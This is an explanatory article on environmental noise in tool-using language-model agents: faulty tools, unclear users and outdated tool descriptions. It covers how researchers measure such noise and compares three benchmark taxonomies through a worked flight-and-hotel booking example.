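# Sources of environmental noise for tool-using language-model agents, and how they are categorised

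## What environmental noise is and where it enters an agent's work

A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Environmental noise is any way that users, tools or tool descriptions depart from the clear, stable and correct behaviour that developers built the agent to expect. For example, a service may time out, a search may return half of its results, a tool's description may be a year out of date, or a customer may contradict what she wrote two messages earlier. The subject has drawn attention because agents that score well on tests without such noise often do worse in real use. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute much of that gap to training and testing methods that assume carefully prepared instructions and dependable tools.

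### One booking, call by call

Suppose a user writes to a travel-booking agent: "I have to be in Vienna by noon on 9 March. Get me there from Lisbon and find me a hotel for two nights. 600 euros for everything." Along with the message, the model receives a tool registry, which lists the names, descriptions and parameters of the tools it can see. Here the tools are `search_flights`, `book_flight`, `search_hotels` and `book_hotel`. Each has a schema, the declared format of its inputs and outputs. In the schema for `search_flights`, the inputs are two airport codes and a date, and the output is a list of flights with times and prices in euros.

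The model first makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. It calls `search_flights` for flights from LIS to VIE on 8 March, since an evening flight the day before leaves some slack. Software around the model runs the request and adds the tool return (whatever text or data comes back) to the conversation. The search returns two flights, at 212 and 340 euros. The model picks the cheaper one and calls `book_flight`, which returns a confirmation code and an arrival time of 22:40 on 8 March. The model uses the arrival time to set the hotel dates, 8 to 10 March, and subtracts the fare from the budget, which leaves 388 euros, or 194 a night. It calls `search_hotels` with those dates and that limit, finds a room at 190 a night, calls `book_hotel`, and reports the total cost of 592 euros to the user.

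*SENTINEL* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents on their failures, represents an agent's attempt as a sequence $\tau = (x, s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T, s_T)$. Here $x$ is the user's request, $s_0$ is the environment's starting state, $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the alternating actions and observations, and $s_T$ is the final state.

The `book_flight` tool calls the airline's application programming interface (API), which defines the requests that the airline's software accepts from other programs and the form of its replies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting such tools to language-model applications, so that one hotel tool can serve many agents. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, an application sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools a server offers and a `tools/call` request to run one of them. The list may vary with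 the user's permissions.

### The booking as a decision process

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that acts on a state it cannot fully see. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines it for tool use as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \Omega, \mathcal{O} \rangle$. The set $\Omega$ contains the possible observations, and the function $\mathcal{O}$ determines which of them the agent receives in a given state. The table applies the elements to the Vienna trip.

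| Element | In the booking | Example of noise |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | What the user really wants, the seats and rooms left, the code behind each tool, the health of each service | Hidden from the agent; trouble here shows only through the other elements |
| Action $a_t$ | A tool name with its arguments, such as `book_flight` and a flight number | Two tools in the registry share one name |
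| Transition $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The airline's system runs the call and one seat fewer remains | The call times out and no seat changes hands |
| Observation $o_t$ | The user's message, the registry and the returns so far | A typo in the city name |
| Reward $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$ | 1 if the trip meets the request within 600 euros, otherwise 0 | A label such as "Fast" on the wrong hotel tool |

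In the last row, the scoring is correct, but the tool's name or description is noisy. Zhou and colleagues categorise this noise under reward because the name and description bear on which choice will score well. Theirs is one of several competing ways to categorise noise. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead divides actions and observations into a user part and a tool part. Asking the traveller a question is also an action, and her reply is an observation that can be as unclear as anything a tool returns.

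The agent works from the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ instead of the state. For a language model, this history is the text of its prompt. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ assigns probabilities to the possible next actions given that history; in practice the policy is the trained model. As long as every tool works as documented, a tool's return value is almost as good as observing the relevant part of the state directly. Once tools become unreliable, the agent cannot tell directly whether the 212-euro fare is stale, or whether an error will clear up on a second try.

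### Clean rule, perturbed rule and the cost of noise

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe clean and noisy environments with two different transition rules. Under the clean rule $P_0$, a valid call to a tool $f$ with arguments $x$ in state $s_t$ reliably returns the documented output $T_f(s_t, x)$, but under the perturbed rule $P_h$ it may not. The rules differ ($P_h \neq P_0$) if, for at least one call in one state, the probability of reaching some next state is different under the two rules.

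This notation combines what happened in the world with what the agent learned about it, and a booking agent has good reason to keep the two apart. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon framework that adds tool failures to existing tests, separates them. When it simulates an explicit failure such as a timeout or a server error, the call never runs, the state stays the same ($s_{t+1} = s_t$), and the agent gets only an error message, so a retry is safe. When it simulates a silent corruption, the call runs normally and only the report to the agent changes. In real bookings, the connection can also drop after the airline takes the payment but before the confirmation arrives, and a retry then buys a second seat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such half-completed calls.

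The cost of noise is the drop in expected success for one fixed policy:

$$V^{\pi}_{P_0} - V^{\pi}_{P_h}$$

Here $V$ is the share of tasks the policy would complete over many attempts. If the booking agent completes 80 of 100 trips with clean tools and 55 with noisy ones, noise lowers its completion rate by 25 percentage points. The policy has to stay fixed because the best way to act under $P_h$ may differ considerably from the best way under $P_0$. Comparing two differently trained agents would mix the effect of the noise with the effect of the training.

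On a sample of 200 tasks and five models, Tian and colleagues measured a gap of roughly 35 to 50 points between clean tools and tools with injected faults. The size of such a gap depends on $P_h$, which the experimenter chooses. In *Bench2Robust*, for example, the small model Qwen3-4B completed about 64% of 402 retail tasks with clean tools. Its success rate fell by about 11 points, to 53.2%, when each call had a 0.95 probability of running clean, and by about 43 points, to 21.6%, when that probability was 0.60. Chen and colleagues describe the 0.60 setting as a severe stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of how often real APIs fail.

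The clean score in the subtraction may also be affected by noise. In *Bench2Robust*, "clean" means that the test returns the simulator's original responses, and simulators can have faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of the code behind agent tests, found a tool in the MedAgentBench test that reports successful execution although it writes nothing. In another test, AgentDojo, a car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored reservation but includes it in the success message. No AgentDojo task uses that tool, so the fault does not affect scores there, but an agent that used it in deployment would have no hint of the error.

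### What does not count as noise

Planning a trip for five people with clashing calendars is hard even if every tool works perfectly. This is task difficulty, and it lowers $V_{P_0}$ itself. Noise does not change the objective but makes the steps towards it less reliable. Wang and colleagues apply this distinction to building tests by requiring that an injected disturbance leave the task solvable, even if harder, so that a failure reflects on the agent and not on a broken task. This rule is sensible for testing, but real disturbances can make a task unsolvable. In some runs from *LiveAgentBench* (2026), a set of real-world challenges, a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio file, and the task failed although the agent had planned the steps correctly. A deliberate attack differs from ordinary noise in having an adversary behind it, such as someone who hides instructions in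 a hotel listing to divert the payment.

Environmental noise can be hard to tell apart from the agent's own mistakes, because a bad argument also produces an error message. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* describes a flight-booking tool that receives a departure date in the past. The date is correctly formatted and passes the schema, but the tool's code rejects it. The environment is working correctly here, and the mistake is the model's. But the proposal also reports that the coding assistant Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when a user gave only a day and a month, and then repeated the identical call three times. Some MCP software was classifying the rejection as a protocol error, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of developer documentation, the model never sees errors of that class. The model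 caused the first failed call, but the repeats were due at least as much to the environment, because the explanation never reached the model.

The accepted remedy returns such rejections to the model, which helps the model but does little for anyone who later sorts the logs. The revised wording gives API failures, input validation errors and business logic errors the same flag, `isError: true`, so a program that counts flags cannot distinguish an airline outage from an impossible date.

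*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on nine public tests and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510, just under 14%, were errors. It grouped the errors by surface form, which provides realistic error messages for training. But the 14% is not a rate of environmental noise, because the form of a message doesn't show whether the agent or the environment caused the error. *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing large collections of agent runs, provides evidence that agents cause a substantial share of such errors. Four models worked through the same 2,737 software-security findings with the same tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tool failures were mostly searches that found nothing (51%), while the two Gemini models mainly ran into file-size limits and missing paths. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 also produced malformed calls, in 303 and 245 steps respectively. Because the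 tools and tasks were the same, such differences must come largely from how each model used the tools.

Failure labels also don't reliably show whether the agent or its environment was at fault. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), another agent test, reports "Tool Failure" in 95.4% of unsuccessful runs, but uses the term for missing, incomplete or misdirected entries that the agents themselves made in calendars, notes and email. An environmental fault can also look like an agent's mistake. Tian and colleagues include a fault in which the agent makes the right call but the software between it and the tool drops or renames an argument. If the tool then reports a missing date, the message reads exactly as it would if the agent had left the date out.

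The clean rule can be applied by asking whether a correctly working tool would have returned the same response to the call. If it would, the error is the agent's. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat calls that have just failed, altered correct calls so that they would fail, and the runtime rejected them with error messages that matched the fault. By this test, the environment had no noise, however many errors the models received. The test is not enough when a tool's documentation leaves out a requirement. The schema in the flight example could not express the requirement that the date be in the future, but an agent can infer that from common sense. It could not infer an unwritten rule that bookings open only 90 days ahead, so an error caused by that rule is arguably the fault of the tool's description.

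### How one bad return spoils later steps

In the Vienna example, the cheaper flight might really cost 260 euros while the search returns 212. That is about 18% too low, within the range of 10 to 25% that *Bench2Robust* uses for its factual errors. No error message appears. The model books the flight, subtracts 212 from 600, looks for rooms up to 194 euros and takes the one at 190. The traveller now owes 640 euros, but the agent tells her 592. Each decision after the first return was reasonable given what the prompt contained, but the false number stayed in the history, and the later tool calls and closing message relied on it. The agent had a recovery path, a sequence of actions that still solves the task, because it could have checked the fare again before booking.

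Wang and colleagues argue that this makes tools a more dangerous source of noise than users. A model can often repair a vaguely worded request from general knowledge, but it cannot work out tonight's fare that way, and the tool return is its only objective evidence of the fare. Asking the model to review its own work may not help much because, as Dong and colleagues observe, a critique from the same policy that failed rarely contradicts a return that is well formed but wrong. *ParaRecover* (2026), which tests how agents locate and repair errors, has a separate level for mistakes that go unnoticed and carry over into later rounds, where the agent may add new ones.

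The effect of noise appears to depend on when it occurs. When Wang and colleagues injected noise early, midway or late in a task, most models' performance fell most when the noise came midway. They tentatively suggest that a model acts cautiously at the start and has few choices left at the end, but midway it commits to a course of action based on the information it has gathered, and mistakes a false tool result for a reliable one.

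If errors carry over from one call to the next, noise should lower accuracy more on chains of dependent calls than on parallel calls, and the results of Tian and colleagues are broadly consistent with this. With faults injected, their twelve models averaged an accuracy of 0.421 on parallel tasks and about 0.367 on sequential ones, though GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.6 did better on the sequential tasks. For most models, accuracy also fell as the number of tools rose. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, for example, scored 0.577 with three tools or fewer and 0.462 with five or more. Longer chains may also be harder when every tool works perfectly, and these scores alone can't separate the two effects. More calls also mean more chances of a fault, which explains part of the decline even without errors carrying over. If each call has a 0.95 probability of being free of noise, a four-call booking is free of noise in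 about 81% of attempts, and an eight-call booking in about 66%.

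## Finding out what goes wrong in real tool environments

Anyone who tests or trains an agent with noise has to decide which faults to include and how often. Researchers have gathered evidence for these choices by annotating logs of real use, replaying agents and recording what the tools returned, searching developers' bug reports, and using their own judgement with human checks. There are also some direct measurements of live tool services, but most are rough.

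### Annotating logs of real use

Logs from a deployed agent are the closest evidence to real use because they record what users wrote and what the tools returned. For AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues analysed what they describe as large-scale logs of users interacting with agents. They annotated the logs by hand, counted how often each problem appeared, and kept the types that were both common and associated with a high interaction cost. This left five types of user noise and five of tool noise. The second criterion makes sense because a typo may turn up every day without changing what the agent does, while a rarer problem, such as a contradictory request, can waste a whole conversation.

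The description of the procedure is only a few sentences long. It omits the number of conversations, where and when they took place, how the annotators defined interaction cost, how much they agreed, and how common each of the ten types was. Several authors work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, but the description doesn't identify the logs as Meituan's. The list is therefore reasonable evidence that these problems occur somewhere, but testers can't use it to decide how often to inject them.

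The logs also determined only the types of noise, not its strength. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the disturbances, and tuned its instructions to lower a strong reference agent's score as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Noise that harms performance in the logs may also fail to do so in a test. One of the ten types is boundary probing, in which users test the limits of the agent's knowledge. On the airline tasks, each of the sixteen models has the same score, to the decimal, with and without boundary probing. Either boundary probing does not affect performance there or the noise never took effect.

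Annotators can easily miss a fault that neither the user nor the agent noticed. For example, if the agent quoted an outdated fare and the traveller never checked her card statement, the transcript looks like a success. Logs also under-represent people who gave up on the agent after a bad first experience.

### Replaying agents and recording the returns

A team without access to deployment logs can run agents on existing tests and save everything the tools return. Dong and colleagues did this with nine public benchmarks, which they chose for variety in interfaces and task length. Together, the benchmarks use MCP servers, web APIs, search systems and file tools. Of the 177,700 returns, 24,510 were errors, which an analyser model sorted into eight families by the wording of the message. The numbers in the table's third column are HTTP status codes, which web servers use to report the result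 of a request. Dong and colleagues did not assign causes, so the last column lists only the more likely causes.

| Family | Share | Typical sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | 500, 502, 503, 504 | Environment |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | 401, 403 | Environment, test set-up or agent |
| Timeout | 14.7% | "Read timeout" | Mostly environment |
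| Resource missing | 10.5% | 404 | Either |
| Argument or validation | 10.2% | 400, 422 | Mostly agent |
| Generic execution exception | 8.3% | "Operation failed" | Unclear |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | 429 | Either |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Connection reset or refused | Environment |

One message can match several families, and the shares are fractions of all matches, so they add up to 100%. Server outages make up a third of the matches but not necessarily a third of the errors. Outages, timeouts, rate limits and network faults together account for 53.1% of matches. If each match were a separate error, about 7% of all returns would have failed for these reasons. This is a very rough estimate of how often the environment caused a failure. An agent can cause a timeout by requesting too much data or hit a rate limit by repeating calls, and some of the missing resources and refused permissions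 were surely not the agent's fault.

Comparing models on the same tools gives another rough check on how many failures come from the environment. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, counts a call as failed if its output shows a crash, an error code or a message that the call did not succeed. It reports a failure rate of 2.3% for GPT-5.4 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both models had made the same mix of calls, the environment could hardly account for more than about 2.3 points of either rate, and most of Gemini's failures would come from the model. They probably didn't, so the split between the two sources is uncertain.

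Benchmarks also add faults of their own. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), which tests agents on MCP tools, lists errors that include a browser missing from the test machine, an API error from a search service, a call without its required `url`, and searches that returned nothing. The missing browser is an installation fault that would disappear once fixed. Running hundreds of attempts in parallel may also trigger rate limits and gateway errors that a single user would not encounter.

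A bigger weakness is that the method finds only returns that look like errors. A fare search that returned 212 euros for a 260-euro ticket would be among the other 153,190 returns, which nobody examined for accuracy. For training, Dong and colleagues drew evenly from the eight families rather than in proportion to the observed frequencies, so network faults were as likely to come up as server outages, although outages had over a hundred times as many matches. This gives an agent practice with rare errors, but the mix is artificial.

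### Searching issue trackers

Zhou and colleagues tied each of the 22 noise types in AgentRobustBench to a published study or a GitHub issue, which is a public bug report on a software project. They searched only the repositories of agent frameworks, MCP servers and tool-use benchmarks, then rechecked every cited issue by hand to confirm that it existed and matched their summary. An appendix lists the candidates they dropped after rechecking.

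Issues are valuable because they often explain the cause of an error. In one, a log-search tool's description gave "1h ago" as the default for a time parameter. Agents copied that text into their calls, but the tool's code accepted only other formats, such as "-1h". The error would look like a bad argument from the agent in a record of error returns, but the issue traces it to the tool's description.

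The 22 types rest on only 14 different issues, so there is less evidence behind them than their number suggests. Five types rest on a single report, in which two servers registered the same tool name and froze OpenAI's agent software. For another type, which combines response-time labels with abbreviated tool names, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the case themselves. Some issues also match their types only loosely. Simulated server errors are matched to an issue in which vLLM, a program that runs language models, disconnected during a benchmark run. Malformed tool returns are matched to one in which Ollama, another such program, produced malformed output that caused a tool call to be lost. As summarised, both faults arose in the software that runs the model, while the benchmark simulates them in the tool. The audit confirms that the reported bugs are real, but it does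 not show that the injected faults reproduce them.

A hand-picked issue also shows only that a failure happened at least once. To get proportions, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) collected up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each of 1,774 MCP server projects. After filtering, it used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads by what failed and how long the failure lasted. Two researchers labelled 117 threads as a check, and the reported agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for how long it lasted. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

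Of the 14,829 threads that the classifier did not rule out as failures, 70% were about explicit errors. About 14% described results that were valid in form but wrong. A record of error messages would not have included these, but people can notice and report them. Another 8% were about calls that never returned, 4% about malformed results and under 2% about slow responses.

The measured persistence of failures depends strongly on the source of evidence. Among the 13,824 reported failures with a clear type and duration, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone fixed the cause, and only 0.75% were transient. Many of the outages and timeouts in the replayed benchmarks were probably temporary, but developers have little reason to report a timeout that clears up on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and present their numbers as proportions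 among reports, suitable for a stress test, and not as failure rates in operation. The number of reports also depends on how many people use a tool and how willing they are to report problems.

Such studies also differ in their definitions. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) also mines repositories, but defines a fault as a defect in the server's own implementation that appears at runtime. An expired password or a rate limit on a working server would presumably not count, although either can stop an agent.

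### Relying on designers' judgement

Tian and colleagues based the fault types in ToolBench-X on where a tool's behaviour can differ from what the agent expects: in the documentation, in the call to the tool, during execution, in the form of the output, or in conflicts between sources. A language model wrote the scenarios, tasks and tools. The team then added the faults, and people reviewed every instance to check that the task was clear, the tools ran, the stored answer was correct, the fault fitted its category and the recovery path worked. The reviewers revised or removed instances that had several plausible answers or gave the answer away.

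These checks are good evidence that the test is fair. They don't include a comparison with faults in real use, so the number of tasks per fault type reflects the designers' choices. But the designers know the right answer to every task, so they can study faults that leave no error message, such as two sources that disagree. With logs or replayed runs, someone would first have to discover that one of the sources was wrong.

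Judgement can also identify a fault that ordinary logs hide, such as the calls in ToolBench-X that change on their way to the tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) provides field evidence of such changes from 47,828 shell calls, the text commands that agents send to an operating system. Of the 426 calls that failed because the system could not parse them, 306 had been valid until the launching software altered them. The agent nevertheless received an error message indicating that its own text was at fault. A wrapper that merged pairs of backslashes was harder to detect, because 80.7% of the affected calls ran the wrong action without any reported error. Designers could have guessed that such changes happen, but they needed measurements to learn that the changes caused over 70% of the parse failures.

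### Measurements of live services

Researchers can check a live service by contacting it at intervals. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026 and repeated the search about 72 hours after confirming 464 of them. By then, 41.6% had disappeared. This figure comes from one independent security researcher, whose search probably included experiments that nobody meant to maintain. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces and judged more than half of the listed projects invalid or of low value. A booking agent connected to three established suppliers should see far less turnover than an agent that picks tools from a public directory.

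YellowMCP, a commercial monitoring service, contacts servers every 5 to 15 minutes. Of the 2,181 servers in its published status counts, 26% were up, 42% were reachable but required a login, 3% were degraded and 28% were down. A login request shows that a server responds, but is little evidence of whether its tools work. The 28% is a share of servers at one moment, so it doesn't mean that a typical server is down 28% of the time. Many of the servers that were down may have been abandoned for good, and an agent in regular use would rarely call them.

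Response times vary even more. *I monitored 11 public MCP servers*, a blog post by the maker of a monitoring tool, reports a range from 97 milliseconds to 21 seconds. Eleven servers are too few to generalise from, but *TraceLab* (2026), a larger record of coding agents' tool calls, also shows a very uneven distribution. The calls took 16.8 seconds on average, but 70% of Claude's finished in under a second, and the 4.9% that ran for over a minute took up 92% of the total tool time. Most of these tools ran on the user's own machine, and some of the time was spent waiting for the user to answer a question, so the figures don't measure web services. They do show why an average is a poor basis for simulated delays or a time limit. A limit of 17 seconds would leave most calls untouched but cut off the long ones, many of which may have been working normally.

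These figures describe servers and delays, not the share of calls that fail in a maintained service under normal use. A team running an agent has to get that share from its own logs.

### A procedure for one's own logs

Standard logs often record only the tool's name and an error code, which is too little to establish the cause of a failure. The following fields are enough in most cases.

| Record for each call | What it helps to find |
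|---|---|
| Task, time and attempt number | Whether five errors are five faults or one fault and four retries |
| Tool, server and version | Faults that began with an update |
| Tool list and schemas as the model saw them | Outdated or misleading descriptions |
| The call as the model wrote it and as the tool received it | Changes on the way |
| The raw return and the text that reached the model | Truncation and lost error messages |
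| Status code, error text and duration | Outages, rate limits and delays |
| Final result of the task | Whether the fault cost anything |

The system in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), which routes a company's tool calls, records completed and failed calls as separate events and counts failures by tool, server and type of error. It also records when the component that selects relevant tools fails and the model receives the full list instead. This second record is worth copying because the longer list affects the agent's choices without producing a failed call. Breaking errors down by tool also matters because a single overall rate would hide differences like those in *STAGE-Claw*, where missing files or paths caused 59.5% of failed file calls and every failed messaging call came from an error inside the tool.

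Error logs should also record whether the task succeeded, because errors are often harmless. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and found comparable error rates in successful and failed tasks. The agent generally recovered from individual errors and failed for other reasons. Ranking faults by frequency alone would have focused effort on errors that the agent could generally recover from.

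The next step is to draw a sample for people to examine. It should include calls that appear to have worked, since otherwise silent faults will never turn up. Suppose the booking agent made 10,000 calls in a month, of which 1,400 returned errors. A random sample of 600 would contain only about 84 errors, so it is better to draw 300 calls from the errors and 300 from the rest. Calls from one task tend to share the same fault, and taking at most one per task keeps a single bad afternoon from dominating the sample. To combine the groups, weight each by its size:

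$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h N_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $N$ is the total number of calls, $N_h$ is the number in group $h$, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of sampled calls from that group in which the environment was at fault.

To check calls that appear to have worked, the examiner needs a second source, such as the fare the airline actually charged. If 9 of the 300 are wrong, the estimate is 3% of 8,600, or 258 defective results in the month. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 480.

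To find the cause of an error, the examiner first compares the call the model wrote with the one the tool received. If they differ, the software in between is at fault. If they match, the examiner checks the call against the schema and documentation from that time, then repeats it alongside a simple call that is known to work. Only searches and other read-only calls are safe to repeat on the live service, so calls such as bookings must be repeated on a test copy of the tool.

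| Original call, repeated | Known good call | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | A temporary fault, now over |
| Fails | Works | A bad argument, or a rule missing from the documentation |
| Fails | Fails | The tool is down or broken |
| Works | Fails | An intermittent fault, or the known call is out of date |

When only the original call fails, two people should independently read the documentation and decide whether the agent could have known better. They should work from records with personal and payment details removed, and be free to leave a case undecided. Suppose they attribute 150 of the 300 errors to the environment and 100 to the agent, and leave 50 undecided. The environment then caused 50% to 67% of the errors, or roughly 700 to 930 in the month. Adding the 258 defective results puts total tool noise at 9.6% to 11.9% of calls, before allowing for sampling error.

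## Sorting the sources of noise into categories

Suppose the booking agent's team finds that about a tenth of its tool calls go wrong through no fault of the agent. To fix these faults or reproduce them in a test, the team has to decide how to group them. Of three published schemes, AgentNoiseBench sorts noise by whether it comes from the user or a tool, AgentRobustBench by which part of the decision process it disturbs, and ToolBench-X by the point in a tool call where actual behaviour diverges from expected behaviour. The same incident can therefore have a different name in each scheme, and some schemes have no category for certain incidents.

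### By side: users and tools

Wang and colleagues define five kinds of user noise and five of tool noise, and illustrate all ten with the same request, in which a passenger asks how many suitcases her reservation allows. When the tool works correctly, it returns an economy ticket with one bag.

| Side | Category | Definition | In the baggage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous instructions | The request is underspecified or lacks explicit constraints | She no longer mentions her reservation |
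| User | Inconsistent instructions | Instructions conflict over the conversation | She thinks the limit is one or three suitcases |
| User | Redundant information | The message includes irrelevant context | She asks the same question twice |
| User | Topic drift | The main task or focus shifts between messages | She also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | The user deliberately tests the limits of the agent's knowledge | She asks whether one extra suitcase would pass, or how to avoid the fee |
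| Tool | Execution failures | No valid response, because a tool or service is unavailable, uninitialised or has a server error | HTTP status 503 |
| Tool | Incomplete responses | Data is missing or partly cut off | The cabin class and the number of paid bags are missing |
| Tool | Erroneous outputs | The return contains wrong or inconsistent facts | First class and three bags |
| Tool | Misleading signals | Unreliable content can divert the agent's reasoning | The correct number, with a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free |
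| Tool | Redundant information | Irrelevant or low-value content lengthens the return | Time stamps, log numbers and a debugging entry |

Some of the examples fit their definitions only loosely. A passenger who is unsure whether she may bring one suitcase or three hasn't contradicted herself, and the agent can look up the answer on her ticket. Asking how to avoid a baggage fee is normal customer behaviour and hardly tests what the agent knows. The incomplete tool result still contains the number of bags, so an agent that needs only that number is unaffected.

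The split between users and tools is easy to apply because a transcript shows where each message came from. But all five kinds of tool noise concern what a call returns, so faults in the tool registry have no category. "Misleading signals", for instance, covers a misleading note in a return but not a misleading tool description. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that real noise is more varied than their two groups. They suggest adding intermittent failures, errors that only certain inputs trigger, and combinations such as an unclear request with a slow and incomplete tool response.

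### By component of the decision process

Zhou and colleagues sort 22 types of noise under four components of the POMDP. In the table, the "correct tool" is the one specified in the test's stored answer.

| Component | Types | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors in the user's message; a rewording of the message, of a tool's description or of a parameter's description, with the meaning kept |
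| Action | 6 | In five types, a second tool has the correct tool's name. It comes with no description or parameters; the correct description and no parameters; no description and wrong parameters; the correct description and wrong parameters; or a swapped description and wrong parameters. In the sixth type, the list gains similar tools that do something else |
| Reward | 6 | A misleading description or a response-time label bears on the choice of tool. Each comes in three versions: the wrong tool's name ends in a word such as "Budget" or "Fast"; it ends in a neutral "1"; or the correct tool's name is an abbreviation |
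| Transition | 6 | The first call returns a timeout, a rate limit, a login or permission error, a server error, a report of a malformed response, or a report of a schema mismatch |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, make the case for this vocabulary. Their argument starts from robotics, where engineers train a control policy in a simulator and then often find that it performs worse on a real machine. They define the loss for a policy $\pi$ as

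$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same performance measure in simulation and in the real environment. Robotics researchers trace this loss to differences in observation, action, transition or reward, and have remedies for each. They vary the simulated sensor images during training so that the policy depends less on any one appearance, filter out actions that the robot can't carry out, learn a correction from simulated to real movements, or refine the reward with a small amount of real data. Liu and colleagues argue that agent researchers are rediscovering the same four gaps without a common language. If they adopted this one, they could compare their tests and reuse the remedies.

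The analogy with robotics works better for some components than for others. In robotics, the action gap concerns a motor that carries out a command late or inexactly. Liu and colleagues' version for language-model agents is a list of tools with overlapping or duplicate entries. A method for coping with slow motors won't help an agent choose between two tools called `search_hotels`. They also treat delay as an action problem for robots but timeouts as a transition problem for agents, and they place redundant tools under both action and reward.

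The paper by Zhou and colleagues is a research agenda, so its claim that the remedies will carry over is still largely a proposal. AgentRobustBench tests one remedy, domain randomization, which means training on many varied versions of an environment. It also uses the four components, but this isn't independent support for the vocabulary because Xiyang Hu and Hua Wei co-wrote both papers. Zhou and colleagues make modest claims for the formal model, describing it as a way of organising the types.

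### By the point where behaviour departs from expectation

Tian and colleagues define five hazards, roughly in the order in which they can affect a call. In specification drift, the documentation no longer matches what the tool does, for example because an update renamed a field, changed a type or switched a unit. The agent can recover by mapping what it sees back to the documented meaning. In an invocation error, the agent picks the right tool, but its call doesn't arrive intact. Software on the way may drop, rename, convert or shorten an argument, fill in a default, or reject the call. The agent then has to check the required inputs and rebuild the call.

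In an execution failure, a valid call reaches the tool, which then times out, loses its connection, crashes or fails to parse something. The agent should retry a limited number of times or switch to another tool, and shouldn't finish with only partial evidence. In output drift, the tool returns the right value in an unstable form, perhaps inside another field or with a unit attached, so the agent has to extract and convert it. In cross-source conflict, an answer depends on several tools whose results are incomplete, inconsistent or in different formats. The agent has to check that each source is complete, convert the results to a common form and resolve the contradictions. A majority vote is not enough, because the correct answer is still the one from the clean version of the task.

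Specification drift and output drift overlap. Tian and colleagues list renamed fields and shifted units under specification drift, and aliases and added units under output drift. Checking the tool's documentation usually settles such cases. If the documented field is `arrival_time` and the tool now always returns `arr_local`, this is specification drift, but if the name varies from one call to the next, it is output drift.

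Pairs of reviewers independently checked 200 of the benchmark's tasks and initially agreed on 91.5% of them. This figure covers both the task's category and the decision to keep, revise or remove it. The designers had also built each fault to fit a category, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how reliably people could categorise unfamiliar faults from a log.

### Twelve incidents in three schemes

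The table applies the definitions to twelve invented incidents from the Vienna booking. One of them involves JSON, a text format that many web tools use to return structured data.

| Incident | AgentNoiseBench | AgentRobustBench | ToolBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_flights` returns a rate-limit error | Execution failures | Transition: rate limit | Execution failure |
| `book_flight` times out, but the airline has issued the ticket | Execution failures | Transition: timeout | Execution failure |
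| `search_hotels` returns 50 of 240 hotels without a warning | Incomplete responses | No type | No clear place |
| `arrival_time` has become `arr_local`, but the schema has the old name | No category | Transition: schema mismatch | Specification drift |
| The fare arrives as 21200, in cents, although the schema promises euros | Erroneous outputs | No type | Specification drift |
| The JSON of a hotel list breaks off halfway | Incomplete responses | Transition: malformed response | Execution failure or output drift |
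| The search returns 212 euros for a 260-euro ticket | Erroneous outputs | No type | No category |
| The airline's tool gives an arrival time of 22:40, the airport's 23:40 | Erroneous outputs | No type | Cross-source conflict |
| Software on the way drops the check-out date, and the hotel tool assumes one night | Erroneous outputs | No type | Invocation error |
| Two servers each offer a tool named `search_hotels` | No category | Action: duplicate name | No category |
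| A description promises free booking, but the tool charges 20 euros | No category | Reward: misleading description | Specification drift |
| After the flight is booked, the traveller moves her trip from 9 to 10 March | Inconsistent instructions or topic drift | No type | No category |

Only three of the twelve incidents fit into every scheme, and the schemes clearly agree on just two of them, the rate limit and the timeout. A retry is safe after the rate limit but buys a second ticket after this timeout, and none of the schemes has a category that records this difference. In AgentRobustBench, a model that retries with the correct call gets full credit. That is fair in the test, where the first call never runs, but it would teach a model the wrong response to this timeout, where the first call has already bought a ticket.

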